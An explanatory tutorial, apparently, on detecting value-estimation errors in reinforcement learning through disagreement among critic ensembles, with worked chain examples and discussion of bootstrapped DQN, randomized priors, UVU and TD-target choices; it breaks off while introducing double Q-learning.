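# Using agreement between value estimates to detect errors in reinforcement learning

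## How value estimates are learned and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number called the reward. For example, a walking robot might be rewarded for forward speed and a game-playing program for scoring points. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Because an action's effects can take many steps to appear, most agents learn to predict future reward and use this prediction, called a value estimate, to choose their actions.

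A value estimate can be badly wrong while training appears to go well. One safeguard is to estimate the same value in more than one way and treat disagreement as a warning. How useful that warning is depends on how the estimates are learned and what makes them wrong.

### Values and the Bellman equation

The agent's policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onwards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when it starts in s, takes action a, and then follows π. Both depend on the policy, so the true values change when the policy changes.

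The definitions imply a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it, the Bellman equation:

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, calls this a consistency condition. The true value function is its only solution.

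In a small example, four states lie in a row: s0, s1, s2 and g. The agent has one action, which always moves it one state to the right. Being in g earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other states earn nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Reward | Steps to g | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0 | 3 | 0.729 |
| s1 | 0 | 2 | 0.81 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 1 |

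We can compute the values by working backwards from g. Nothing comes after g, so V(g) = 1. Then V(s2) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, V(s1) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and V(s0) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Because there is only one action, Q and V are equal. Each value is 0.9 raised to the number of steps to g.

The example gives the reward for being in a state. This matches the matrix form v = r + γPv in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023), where r lists one reward per state and P holds the probabilities of moving between states. Sutton and Barto instead give the reward for the move between states and set the value of the final state to zero. Under their convention, the same chain, with a reward of 1 for the move into g, has the values 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. If a programmer mixes the two conventions in one check, the values of s0,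 s1 and s2 will differ by a factor of 0.9 even if both estimates are correct.

### Learning a guess from a guess

An agent seldom knows the probabilities in the Bellman equation, so it has to learn values from experience. It can wait until the episode ends and move its estimate towards the return that actually followed (the Monte Carlo method). Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. After each step it makes the update

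V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. The sum r + γV(s′) is the TD target, and the whole bracket, target minus current estimate, is the TD error. The target itself contains an estimate, and this use of one estimate to train another is what the field calls bootstrapping.

If α = 1 and every estimate starts at 0, the first episode on the four-state chain changes only g, to 1, because the targets for s0, s1 and s2 are all 0. Value then moves back one state per episode, with s2 reaching 0.9 in the second, s1 reaching 0.81 in the third, and s0 reaching 0.729 in the fourth. Monte Carlo learning would learn all four values in a single episode, but it cannot learn before an episode ends, and some tasks never end. Sutton and Barto add that TD methods have usually converged faster than Monte Carlo methods in practice on tasks with randomness. For a fixed policy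 and a table with one entry per state, TD learning provably converges to the true values if the step size shrinks suitably.

Real problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a function with adjustable weights, usually a neural network. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. A learned value function used to train a policy is called a critic, and the policy is called the actor. In Sutton and Barto's one-step actor-critic method, the actor picks an action and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent computes the TD error and moves the critic's estimate for the old state towards the target. It then makes the action taken more probable if the TD error was positive and less probable if it was negative.

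For continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, designers often train the actor directly to output the action with the highest Q. *Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this actor as an approximation of the rule "take the action that maximises Q". Whether the agent follows that rule exactly or uses an actor to approximate it, the critic's mistakes affect the agent's behaviour, which determines the data the critic learns from next.

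### TD error, value error and chance

The value error is the critic's estimate minus the true value. It is the quantity one would like to know, and it is usually out of reach: Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, point out that nobody can obtain the true value function without the underlying model of the environment. The TD error, by contrast, is available at every step, but small TD errors can hide large value errors. (Fujimoto and colleagues define the TD error with the opposite sign, and Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, show that a second meaning of the term, the change between successive predictions, gives different numbers in neural networks.)

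Sutton and Barto's example of a commuter predicting the time needed to get home shows how the TD error, the error against the observed return, and the value error differ. On leaving the highway, the driver expects the rest of the trip to take 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10. With minutes as the "reward" and no discount, the TD target is 20 and the TD error is 5. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes, so the estimate is 8 minutes below the observed return. The value error is the difference between the estimate and the average time from that exit. If that average is 15 minutes, the value error is zero and the delay was due to chance.

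That bad luck is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment that remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more experience can reduce it. An identity in Sutton and Barto's book separates the corresponding errors. The mean squared gap between returns and estimates equals the mean squared value error plus the variance of the returns around their true mean. Learning can reduce only the value error, and some of that may persist even with unlimited data if the critic's functional form cannot represent the true values. Disagreement between estimates is meant to indicate epistemic uncertainty, so a check that reacts to noisy returns is measuring the wrong thing. The four-state chain has no randomness, so every error there is an error of learning.

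### Where value errors come from

With little data, an estimate stays close to where it started. Sutton and Barto ran TD learning on a random walk over five states, A to E, where leaving at the right end earns 1 and leaving at the left end earns 0. All estimates began at 0.5. The first episode changed only the estimate for A, and with a step size of 0.1 the update lowers it to 0.45, while the true value is 1/6. After 100 episodes the estimates were about as close to the true values as they ever came, but they kept fluctuating with the latest outcomes because the step size stayed constant. Scarce data can also mislead the critic about the effects of actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) notes that in a random environment, any finite set of visits gives a biased estimate of which states follow an action.

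The same paper uses the term "extrapolation error" for a related problem, in which the TD target uses the value of an action that the data barely contain. *For SALE* (2023) explains that training draws the state from the dataset but often takes the action from the current policy, so Q(s, a) is effectively a guess if the pair is absent from the data.

The errors in such guesses may not cancel out. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in several fixed datasets with the actions that maximise the learned Q. The dataset actions averaged roughly 0.6 to 0.8 of the maximum size. The maximising actions were almost always at the edge of the permitted range, where there were no data to correct Q if it was too high. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling inside the network, did not fix this.

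An agent that still interacts with its environment has some protection against overrating an action, since it can try the action and observe the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an offline agent, which learns from a fixed dataset, cannot check its extrapolations this way. The protection is probably incomplete even online, since *For SALE* reports extrapolation error with its own method. That method gives the critic a much higher-dimensional description of states and actions, so an unseen action can look very different from the seen ones.

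Bootstrapping spreads an error from the state where it began to other states. Suppose that the data from the four-state chain contain the three moves but never the reward at g, and that the critic's initial estimate for g happens to be 2. TD learning then settles on 1.8 for s2, 1.62 for s1 and 1.458 for s0. Each is double the true value, yet every TD error in the data is zero. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how, in general, errors in initial values can persist, spill over to other states, and become correlated between states. This correlation makes errors harder to detect by comparing neighbouring estimates, because the neighbours share the same error.

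Value estimates can also grow without bound instead of settling on a wrong answer. Suppose a critic with a single weight w assigns value w to one state and 2w to the next, with no reward and a discount of 0.9. The true values are 0. If the agent trains only on the move between these two states, the TD error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. A positive w therefore grows, which raises the target and makes w grow again. This requires three conditions, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad: function approximation (both values depend on w), bootstrapping, and off-policy training (the data's distribution differs from what the policy would produce). Real cases are often less obvious. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), value estimates may spike and recover, damaging the policy in the process, without leaving a visible trace in the training loss.

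Taking the maximum of noisy value estimates also introduces an upward bias. Q-learning, a common TD method, trains Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is +0.1 in three cases out of four and −0.1 in the other, so the maximum averages 0.05 even though neither estimate is biased. With ten such actions, the average is almost 0.1. In general, the expected maximum of noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expectations.

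Sutton and Barto designed a task to show this effect. The agent can go right and finish with 0, or go left to a state with many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a variance of 1. Going left is the worse choice, yet Q-learning strongly favoured it at first, and even in the long run chose it about 5% more often than was optimal. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolated the cause by adding zero-mean noise to the Q-values inside the target. The estimates converged above the optimal values when the target used a maximum, but the noise had very little effect when the target used the policy's average instead.

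Actor-critic methods can also overestimate values, because the actor is trained to choose actions with the highest estimated Q. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) measured a clear overestimation in DDPG, a widely used actor-critic method, across a million steps of simulated robot control. The bias per update may be slight, but *Edge Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2024) describes a feedback loop in which an inaccurate critic rates a poor action too highly and later policy updates reinforce that action.

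In practice, these sources of error amplify one another. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a case in the Atari game *Alien*. A reward raises the estimate for an action in one state, and the network generalises the increase to the same action in the next state. The maximum then selects that inflated estimate, and bootstrapping carries it back into the estimate for the first state. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) finds a similar loop in offline learning, involving actions outside the data. No new experience interrupts this loop, and the errors can grow larger when the dataset is small. The four-state chain has only one action, so it involves neither extrapolation to untried actions nor maximisation. It can illustrate only the errors that come from missing data and from bootstrapping.

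### What a violated condition proves

Every check discussed here relies on a condition that the true quantities must satisfy. If the learned quantities violate it, at least one of them is wrong, but the condition does not identify which. On the chain, V(s1) must equal 0.9 × V(s2), and the true values are 0.81 for s1 and 0.9 for s2. If an agent has learned 0.81 for s1 and 1.2 for s2, the two sides are 0.81 and 1.08, a gap of 0.27, and the error is all in s2. If it has instead learned 0.54 and 0.9, the sides are 0.54 and 0.81, which gives the same gap, but the error is all in s1.

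The size of the gap gives a lower bound on the larger of the two value errors. The gap equals the value error at s1 minus 0.9 times the value error at s2, up to sign, so a gap of 0.27 means that at least one error has a magnitude of 0.27 / 1.9, about 0.14, or more. The gap gives no upper bound, because two large errors can cancel.

Agreement between value estimates therefore does not prove that they are correct. The doubled estimates above (1.458, 1.62, 1.8 and 2) satisfy the Bellman equation exactly at s0, s1 and s2, and only the missing reward at g would have revealed the error. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the values are exactly right if the Bellman equation holds for every state and action. They also prove that if the dataset lacks even one state-action pair that the policy would go on to visit, some value function satisfies the equation perfectly on the data and still has an arbitrarily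 large value error. Agreement would be proof only if the condition being checked had a unique solution and had been verified for every state and action, and agents learn from samples because they cannot do that.

A mismatch between value estimates proves an error only under certain conditions, and I suspect many false alarms occur because these conditions aren't met. Both estimates must refer to the same policy, discount and reward convention. If one critic lags behind a changing actor, the two estimates may differ because they are for different policies. The Bellman equation also concerns averages. In a random environment, a single transition can give a nonzero TD error even when every value is exactly right, so one mismatch is weak evidence, and only a mismatch in the averages proves an error.

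### Choices in building a check

The simplest comparison uses an ensemble, a set of critics that estimate the same value but differ in their initial weights, data, training target or form. Their estimates should be equal, and the usual measure of disagreement is the standard deviation. If three critics estimate V(s0) as 0.70, 0.73 and 0.76, the standard deviation is about 0.02. It rises to about 0.22 if the estimates are 0.46, 0.73 and 1.00. A flag is a rule that marks an estimate as unreliable when disagreement passes a threshold. A threshold of 0.1 would flag the second set but not the first. A practitioner can instead compare a value with a prediction from a learned model of the environment, the expected discounted number of future visits to each state (the successor measure), or the temporal distance to a goal. On the chain, a learned distance of 3 from s0 to g implies a value of 0.9³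 = 0.729.

The usefulness of any comparison between value estimates depends on how independent their errors are. Critics that share data, network layers or a TD target tend to make the same mistakes, and an error common to all of them does not change how much they disagree. However, separate networks take more memory and computation, and splitting the data leaves each critic with less to learn from.

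An agent can respond to a flag by using a lower value in the TD target, avoiding the action, or handing control to a safer policy. Unless it is training offline, it can also visit the flagged state and collect the missing data. Some of these responses feed the disagreement back into training and so change the estimates that the check compares. Logging the flag without acting on it avoids this but leaves any errors uncorrected.

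The flags should be tested against measured returns rather than more estimates. We can run the policy many times from flagged and unflagged states, average the returns from each state, and check whether the flagged estimates are further from those averages. A single run is not enough in a random environment, as the example of the commuter's truck shows. On the four-state chain, one run gives the exact answer, so the chain is useful for finding bugs in a check but of little use for learning how often its flags are right.

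## Training several critics and measuring their disagreement

To build an ensemble check, a designer chooses the number of critics, K, how to make them differ, the statistic that measures their disagreement, and the level of disagreement that triggers a flag. The check is useful only if the critics agree where the data determine the value and disagree elsewhere.

### Why critics with the same data disagree

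The simplest way to make critics differ is to train each with a different random seed. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defines a deep ensemble as several networks with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training makes the networks' outputs similar where there are data, but elsewhere their outputs still depend partly on their random initial weights.

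The four-state chain shows this when each critic is a table with one entry per state. Suppose again that the data contain the three moves but never the reward at g, and that three critics start with values of 0.6, 1.0 and 2.0 for g. TD learning takes their estimates for s0 to 0.437, 0.729 and 1.458. Every TD error is then zero, but the three estimates have a standard deviation of 0.43, so their disagreement reveals a gap in the data that the TD errors miss. Once the agent observes the reward at g, all three estimates for s0 move to 0.729 and the disagreement disappears. However, if all three critics had started with a value of 2.0 for g, they would have agreed on estimates twice as large as the correct values.

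Training a neural network on the data also changes its estimates for states that the agent has not visited. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) derives this effect for infinitely wide networks. After training, the estimate for a state-action pair equals its initial estimate plus a weighted sum of the initial TD errors in the data. The weights depend on how similar the pair is to the pairs in the data, by a measure that depends on the network. A pair that resembles nothing in the data gets almost no correction, so the critics still differ there about as much as they did before training.

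In this formula, the observed rewards add the same amount to every critic's estimate, so they cancel out of the spread. If a sensor records one reward wrongly, critics of this kind will all learn the wrong value and their disagreement will not change, so it cannot be used to detect the error.

Random seeds may also produce too little variety. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) and *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks used in place of engineering simulations, warn that ensemble members can be so similar that their spread understates the uncertainty.

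### Bootstrapped DQN

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, applied ensembles to DQN (deep Q-network), a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The name refers to the statistical bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping in TD learning. The statistical method involves drawing many new datasets at random from the original one, repeating the estimate on each, and seeing how much the results vary.

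"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" uses a network with shared lower layers and K separate output branches, called heads, each of which estimates Q. When the agent stores a transition, it also stores a random mask that determines which heads will train on it. Each head has its own TD target. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random and takes the actions with the highest Q-values under that head until the episode ends. If a head's estimates are too high in an unexplored region, the agent will go there when it follows that head, and the resulting data will correct the estimates.

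On 49 Atari games, a version with ten heads reached human performance about 30% faster on average than ordinary DQN, but its peak scores were similar. It took less than 20% more computing time because the heads share most of the network, though this sharing also makes the heads less diverse.

On Atari, the agent unexpectedly performed about as well without the masks, when every head trained on every transition, so the reported results use no resampling. Osband and colleagues suggest that because the heads start from different weights and learn from different targets, small initial differences can grow. They also point out that Atari games are deterministic, so one observation of a transition is enough to know its outcome. On a separate regression task with noisy data, resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates. The Atari result is therefore weak evidence that the masks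 can be dropped in random environments.

The paper also reports that the heads voted for the same action at clearly crucial decisions and for different actions at less important steps. This is encouraging, but heads can agree on which action is best while all overestimating its value.

### Adding fixed random priors

Bootstrapped DQN can fail to detect uncertainty when the agent has never seen a reward. Every resampled dataset then contains only zero rewards, so all the heads may learn to predict zero everywhere and agree even in states that the agent has never visited.

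Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a second network to each critic. This network has random weights that never change, and its output is the critic's prior function p:

Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β p_k(s, a)

Training adjusts only f_k, the trainable part of critic k, and β sets the scale of the prior. Suppose the target for a visited pair is 0.9 and the scaled priors of two critics give 0.3 and −0.2 there. The trainable parts learn 0.6 and 1.1, so both critics output 0.9. At an unvisited pair, training does not force the trainable parts to cancel the priors, so the critics usually differ.

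The main test was an N × N grid in which the agent drops one row per step and chooses to go left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that goes right at every step reaches the reward of 1. With 20 critics and grids of up to 60 × 60, only the ensemble with priors scaled well. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, whereas the number of episodes random exploration needs grows like 2^N. On a harder version of cartpole, in which the agent must swing a pole upright and balance it, the ensemble with priors was the only method in the comparison to obtain a positive reward.

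The paper also tried a penalty that keeps each critic's weights close to their random initial values, and found little or no benefit. Its explanation is that a network has a huge number of weights and few outputs, so it makes more sense to impose the prior on the outputs. *RewardUQ* (2026) nevertheless uses this penalty to keep the heads of an ensemble diverse. Its heads are reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers. Each head is a small network on top of pretrained features, and the penalty may work better in that setting.

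Other designs vary more than the seed. *UACER* (2025) gives its critics different architectures and initial weights. In supervised learning, *CLEAR* (2025) trains five networks that differ in initial weights, resampled data, learning rate, learning-rate schedule and added input noise. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* describes "repulsive" ensembles, which add a training term that pushes the members apart. A designer who uses repulsion or a prior partly sets the size of the disagreement. For example, if β is so small that the priors vary by only 0.01, a threshold of 0.1 will seldom flag anything, even when the agent has little data.

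### When the spread approximates posterior uncertainty

In Bayesian statistics, we start with a prior distribution over the unknown quantity and update it with data to obtain a posterior distribution, whose width is a precise measure of epistemic uncertainty. In 2018, Osband and colleagues proved that an ensemble can reproduce the posterior exactly in the special case where the prediction is linear in the weights, the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and the prior is Gaussian. For each member, we must draw separate weights from the prior, add fresh noise to the observed targets, and fit the noisy targets with a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights.

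An example with a single unknown weight shows why ensemble members need both random prior weights and noisy targets. Suppose the weight's prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe a value of 1 with noise of variance 1. The exact posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Each ensemble member draws a weight w from the prior and a noisy target y with mean 1 and variance 1, and its best fit is (w + y)/2. Over many members, these fits also have mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. If every member uses the same target without added noise, or the same prior weight with noisy targets, the variance falls by half to 0.25.

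Critics in deep reinforcement learning do not meet these conditions. Their networks are nonlinear, and their TD targets are not independent observations because they contain the critics' own estimates. Zanger and colleagues note that researchers still debate how to apply Bayesian methods correctly to TD learning. It is safer to treat the spread as a score that needs calibrating than as a probability of error.

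Two popular alternatives fail even simple versions of this test. Dropout switches off random units in a single network, and some researchers treat the resulting variation in its output as uncertainty. Osband and colleagues show that this variation need not shrink when the same data are repeated many times. Distributional reinforcement learning predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of their average, which measures aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the returns themselves. For example, after a thousand tosses of a fair coin, we know the chance of heads quite precisely, but the next toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails.

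### How many critics, and which statistic

The measured spread is unreliable when there are few critics. Zanger and colleagues prove that the sample variance of independently trained, infinitely wide critics follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, as it does for any sample from a normal distribution. The figures below follow from that result.

| Number of critics | Typical error of the variance estimate | Chance that the measured standard deviation is under half the true one |
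|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 71% | 9% |
| 10 | 47% | 1% |
| 20 | 32% | under 0.1% |

Three critics would therefore miss many uncertain states by chance alone. The calculation assumes the critics are independent, and critics built as heads on shared layers are likely to miss more.

The experiments also suggest that adding critics brings diminishing returns. On the Atari game *Breakout*, a small number of heads gave most of the benefit of bootstrapped DQN. Larger ensembles did better in the grid experiments with priors, but the gains levelled off relatively early. Both papers measured how well the agent explored, and flagging errors may need more critics than these results imply. An exploring agent follows one critic at a time and can correct a bad choice in a later episode, whereas a flag depends on the spread of the critics' estimates at a single state. Ten to twenty critics seems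 a reasonable starting point if there is enough compute.

In small ensembles, the standard deviation depends noticeably on whether the formula divides by K or K − 1. For the earlier estimates of 0.46, 0.73 and 1.00, dividing by K gives 0.22, while dividing by K − 1, as *RewardUQ* does, gives 0.27. The range, here 0.54, is easier to read but tends to grow with the size of the ensemble. For normally distributed estimates, it averages about 1.7 true standard deviations with three critics and 3.1 with ten, so a threshold set for three critics will not suit ten.

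Another common statistic is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of 1 and a standard deviation computed by dividing by K, the same three estimates give 0.51. This cautious estimate of the value is useful for choosing actions but is a poor flag for errors, because it can be low either when the critics disagree or when they all give the state a low value.

*Ensemble-MIX* (2025) uses kurtosis, which measures how much a few outlying estimates dominate the spread. Kurtosis stays the same if every deviation from the mean doubles, so it can detect an outlier but doesn't measure the size of the disagreement. The paper cautions that variation between critics can reflect noise in the environment as well as lack of knowledge.

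*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty with an ensemble of critics that each predict a distribution of returns. Suppose two critics both predict a return of 0 or 1 with equal probability. They agree completely, and all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one critic instead predicts 0 for certain and the other predicts 1 for certain, the average value is still 0.5, but all the uncertainty is epistemic.

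Sometimes the agent only has to pick the better of two actions. If one critic rates the actions at 0.5 and 0.6 and another rates them at 0.9 and 1.0, the standard deviation for each action is 0.2, yet both critics rate the second action 0.1 higher. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) preserves this relationship between the values by treating each critic's output as a single vector with one value per action. A simpler option is to compute the difference between the two values for each critic and measure its spread across critics, which is zero here.

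The threshold depends on the scale of the task's values. A standard deviation of 0.1 is large on the chain, where the true values run from 0.729 to 1, but negligible in a game with scores in the thousands. The only way to choose the threshold is to compare the critics' estimates with measured returns.

### Universal value-function uncertainties

An ensemble of 20 critics needs about 20 times the memory and computation of one. Zanger and colleagues propose universal value-function uncertainties (UVU), a method that replaces the ensemble with a fixed random network F and a single trained network U.

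1. Give F random weights and never train it.
2. For each transition from (s, a) to s′ in the data, draw the next action a′ from the policy and compute a synthetic reward, F(s, a) − γF(s′, a′).
3. Train U by TD learning on the synthetic rewards, so that the target for U(s, a) is the synthetic reward plus γU(s′, a′).
4. Use the squared difference between U(s, a) and F(s, a) as the measure of uncertainty.

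Both networks also receive a description of the policy, so one pair can work for many policies. Neither network uses the environment's real rewards, and an ordinary critic still estimates the value itself.

The synthetic reward is defined so that F(s, a) always equals that reward plus γF(s′, a′), which makes F a correct value function for it. Like any critic, U is certain to learn the correct values, in this case F's, only if the data cover everything the policy would go on to do.

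On the chain, let F be 0.3 at s2 and 0.8 at g. The synthetic reward for the move from s2 to g is 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.42. If the data don't include what happens at g, U(g) stays at its initial value, say 0.2, and U(s2) becomes −0.42 + 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.24. U is then wrong by 0.6 at g, 0.54 at s2, 0.486 at s1 and 0.437 at s0, although every TD error is zero. If the data include the end of the episode, the synthetic reward at g is 0.8, U learns it, and all four errors become zero. Because we know F, we can measure the error of U directly, which we can't do for a real value function.

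An older method, random network distillation (RND), also trains one network to match a fixed random one, but by direct imitation at each visited state. Its error shows whether a state is new. In the chain example, the RND error would be close to zero at s0 because the agent has visited s0 often, even though the value of s0 depends on a reward the agent has never seen. The UVU error at s0 includes the uncertainty about that reward.

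Zanger and colleagues prove that in infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error of UVU equals the variance of an ensemble of critics. Training changes the difference between U and F just as it changes an ordinary critic's random starting function. That difference starts with twice the variance because it combines two independent random networks, and the factor of one half corrects for this. A single pair of networks gives one noisy sample of the variance, so in practice U and F have many heads (512 in the experiments). In the same infinite-width limit, M heads estimate the variance as precisely as M + 1 separate critics.

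The test task, GoToDoor, is a small grid with four coloured doors. The agent receives a target colour and earns 1 each time it opens the right door within 50 steps. The fixed dataset came from a policy that was competent when the target door was on the south or west wall and followed a random network when it was on the north or east wall. Before each episode, the agent could reject four of the six colours and then had to attempt one of the other two. A good uncertainty estimate should lead it to reject tasks with poor data. The table gives the average returns for the smallest and largest grids.

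| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single critic, random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| 3 critics with priors | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| 15 critics with priors | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| 35 critics with priors | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU matched the ensemble of 35 critics, with overlapping 90% confidence intervals on both grids. Plain RND did worse than random rejection, probably because the dataset contains most combinations of grid and task, so novelty is a poor guide to which ones went badly. On the largest grid, increasing the ensemble from 3 to 15 critics added 1.45 to the return, and increasing it from 15 to 35 added another 0.44.

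The results are good, but they come from one family of small grids, and the return only indirectly tests whether the uncertainty estimates track value errors. The proof also assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed policy and stable TD learning. The equivalence with an ensemble is least certain in actor-critic methods, because the actor keeps changing during training and so violates the fixed-policy assumption.

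### Epistemic value estimation

*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) also avoids training an ensemble. Its agent trains one network to predict the distribution of returns, then estimates how tightly the data constrain each weight. It treats the weights as Gaussian, centred on their trained values, with less variance where the constraint is tighter or there is more data. To measure uncertainty, the agent draws several sets of weights from this Gaussian and compares the values they give. It can draw any number of sets, while an ensemble of K critics gives only K estimates.

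On Bsuite, a collection of 468 small test tasks, the method performed about as well as a 20-member bootstrapped DQN with priors, with a twentieth of the parameters. After 100 random episodes on a 30 × 30 version of the grid task, its uncertainty was highest in unvisited states and roughly declined as the number of visits increased. This result is more relevant to flagging errors than a score for exploration is.

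The approximation is cruder than an ensemble in some ways. The version tested ignores correlations between weights and considers only variations around one trained network, whereas separate critics can settle on different solutions. Exploration also collapsed when Schmitt and colleagues used the standard ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, instead of a variant with a small slope there. They suspect that the zero gradients interfere with the estimate of how tightly the data constrain the weights.

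### Comparing values instead of internal features

Differences between the critics' hidden layers don't necessarily mean that the critics disagree about a state's value. These layers contain far more numbers than the final output, but the numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose one critic represents a state by the features (1, 0) and multiplies them by output weights (0.9, 0), while another uses the features (0, 1) and output weights (0, 0.9). Both critics give the state the value 0.9, despite their different features. Multiplying a critic's features by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 would also leave its value estimate unchanged.

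*Quantifying Representation Reliability in Self-Supervised Learning Models* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that when networks learn features from unlabelled data, their features can differ by any amount even if the predictions built on them agree exactly. Park and colleagues therefore compare networks by checking whether an input has the same nearest neighbours in each network's feature space, which rotating the space does not affect. Critics' outputs can be compared directly because they are all in the same unit, expected discounted reward.

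Critics' outputs are comparable only if training fixes their scale and zero point. *RewardUQ* describes reward models that learn only from which of two answers people prefer. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so two heads can predict the same preferences while their scores differ by 10 points on every answer. Unless training also fixes the constant, the standard deviation across heads can be large even when they agree on every preference.

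Rewards sometimes only weakly determine the overall level of a critic's values. If we raise every value by a constant c, the TD error for a move between two non-final states changes by (1 − γ)c. With a discount factor of 0.99, raising every value by 1 changes those TD errors by only 0.01, so critics may take a long time to settle on the same level. Early in training, some of their disagreement may therefore be a uniform offset, from which we can learn little about any particular state. Subtracting each critic's average value over a fixed set of states shows how much of the spread comes from this offset. The offset is still a value error, so any check of absolute values should include it.

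## Choosing the temporal-difference target for each critic

A critic's TD target contains a value estimate for the next state, and with several critics, the designer must choose which critic's estimate to use. This choice determines whether disagreement about a later state reaches the earlier states whose values depend on it. Unfortunately, the targets that best prevent overestimation also remove most of this disagreement.

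### How targets carry errors and uncertainty backwards

As the doubled estimates on the four-state chain showed, bootstrapping carries an error backwards and multiplies it by 0.9 at each step. If several critics make different errors at s1 and each learns from its own estimate, the standard deviation of their estimates at s0 is still 0.9 times that at s1.

The uncertainty Bellman equation describes this process in terms of variances:

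u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + γ² E[ u(s′, a′) ]

Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and next state for this step, and E is the average over next states and actions. If states never repeat within an episode and the uncertainties at different steps are independent, u is an upper bound on the variance of Q. If the only uncertainty on the chain is a standard deviation of 0.2 at g (a variance of 0.04), multiplying the variance by 0.81 at each step gives standard deviations of 0.18 at s2, 0.162 at s1 and 0.146 at s0. An ensemble produces the same numbers without solving this equation if each critic uses its own estimate in its target.

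### Four targets on the chain

Suppose two critics give s1 the values 0.9 and 0.7. The true values are 0.81 for s1 and 0.729 for s0. The table shows what the critics learn for s0 under four targets. The standard deviations use the number of critics as the divisor.

| Value of s1 used in the target | Critic 1 at s0 | Critic 2 at s0 | Average error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each critic's own estimate | 0.81 | 0.63 | −0.009 | 0.09 |
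| Mean of the critics | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.009 | 0 |
| Minimum of the critics | 0.63 | 0.63 | −0.099 | 0 |
| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 0.675 | 0.675 | −0.054 | 0 |

With independent targets, the critics still disagree at s0, and a threshold of 0.05 would flag that state. The other three targets are shared, so the critics agree exactly at s0 whatever error the target contains. A shared minimum gives an error of about −0.10. It can also fail to remove an overestimate. If the critics had given s1 the values 1.2 and 1.0, both would have learned 0.9 for s0, which is 0.171 too high.

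Independent critics can still provide a cautious value. Their mean at s0 is 0.72, and subtracting their standard deviation of 0.09 gives 0.63, the same number that the shared minimum produces. If the agent subtracts the standard deviation after training, it preserves the disagreement between critics. If it subtracts inside the target, the penalty becomes part of every critic's value, and nobody can recover it from their spread.

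In actor-critic methods, independent critics usually evaluate the same policy, because the actor supplies the next action for all of them. In Q-learning, each critic may give the highest value to a different next action, so some of the disagreement between their estimates can reflect different policies instead of errors.

### Targets that reduce overestimation

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses two critics to remove the upward bias that comes from maximising over noisy estimates. One critic chooses the next action and the other supplies its value:

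target for A = r + γ Q_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

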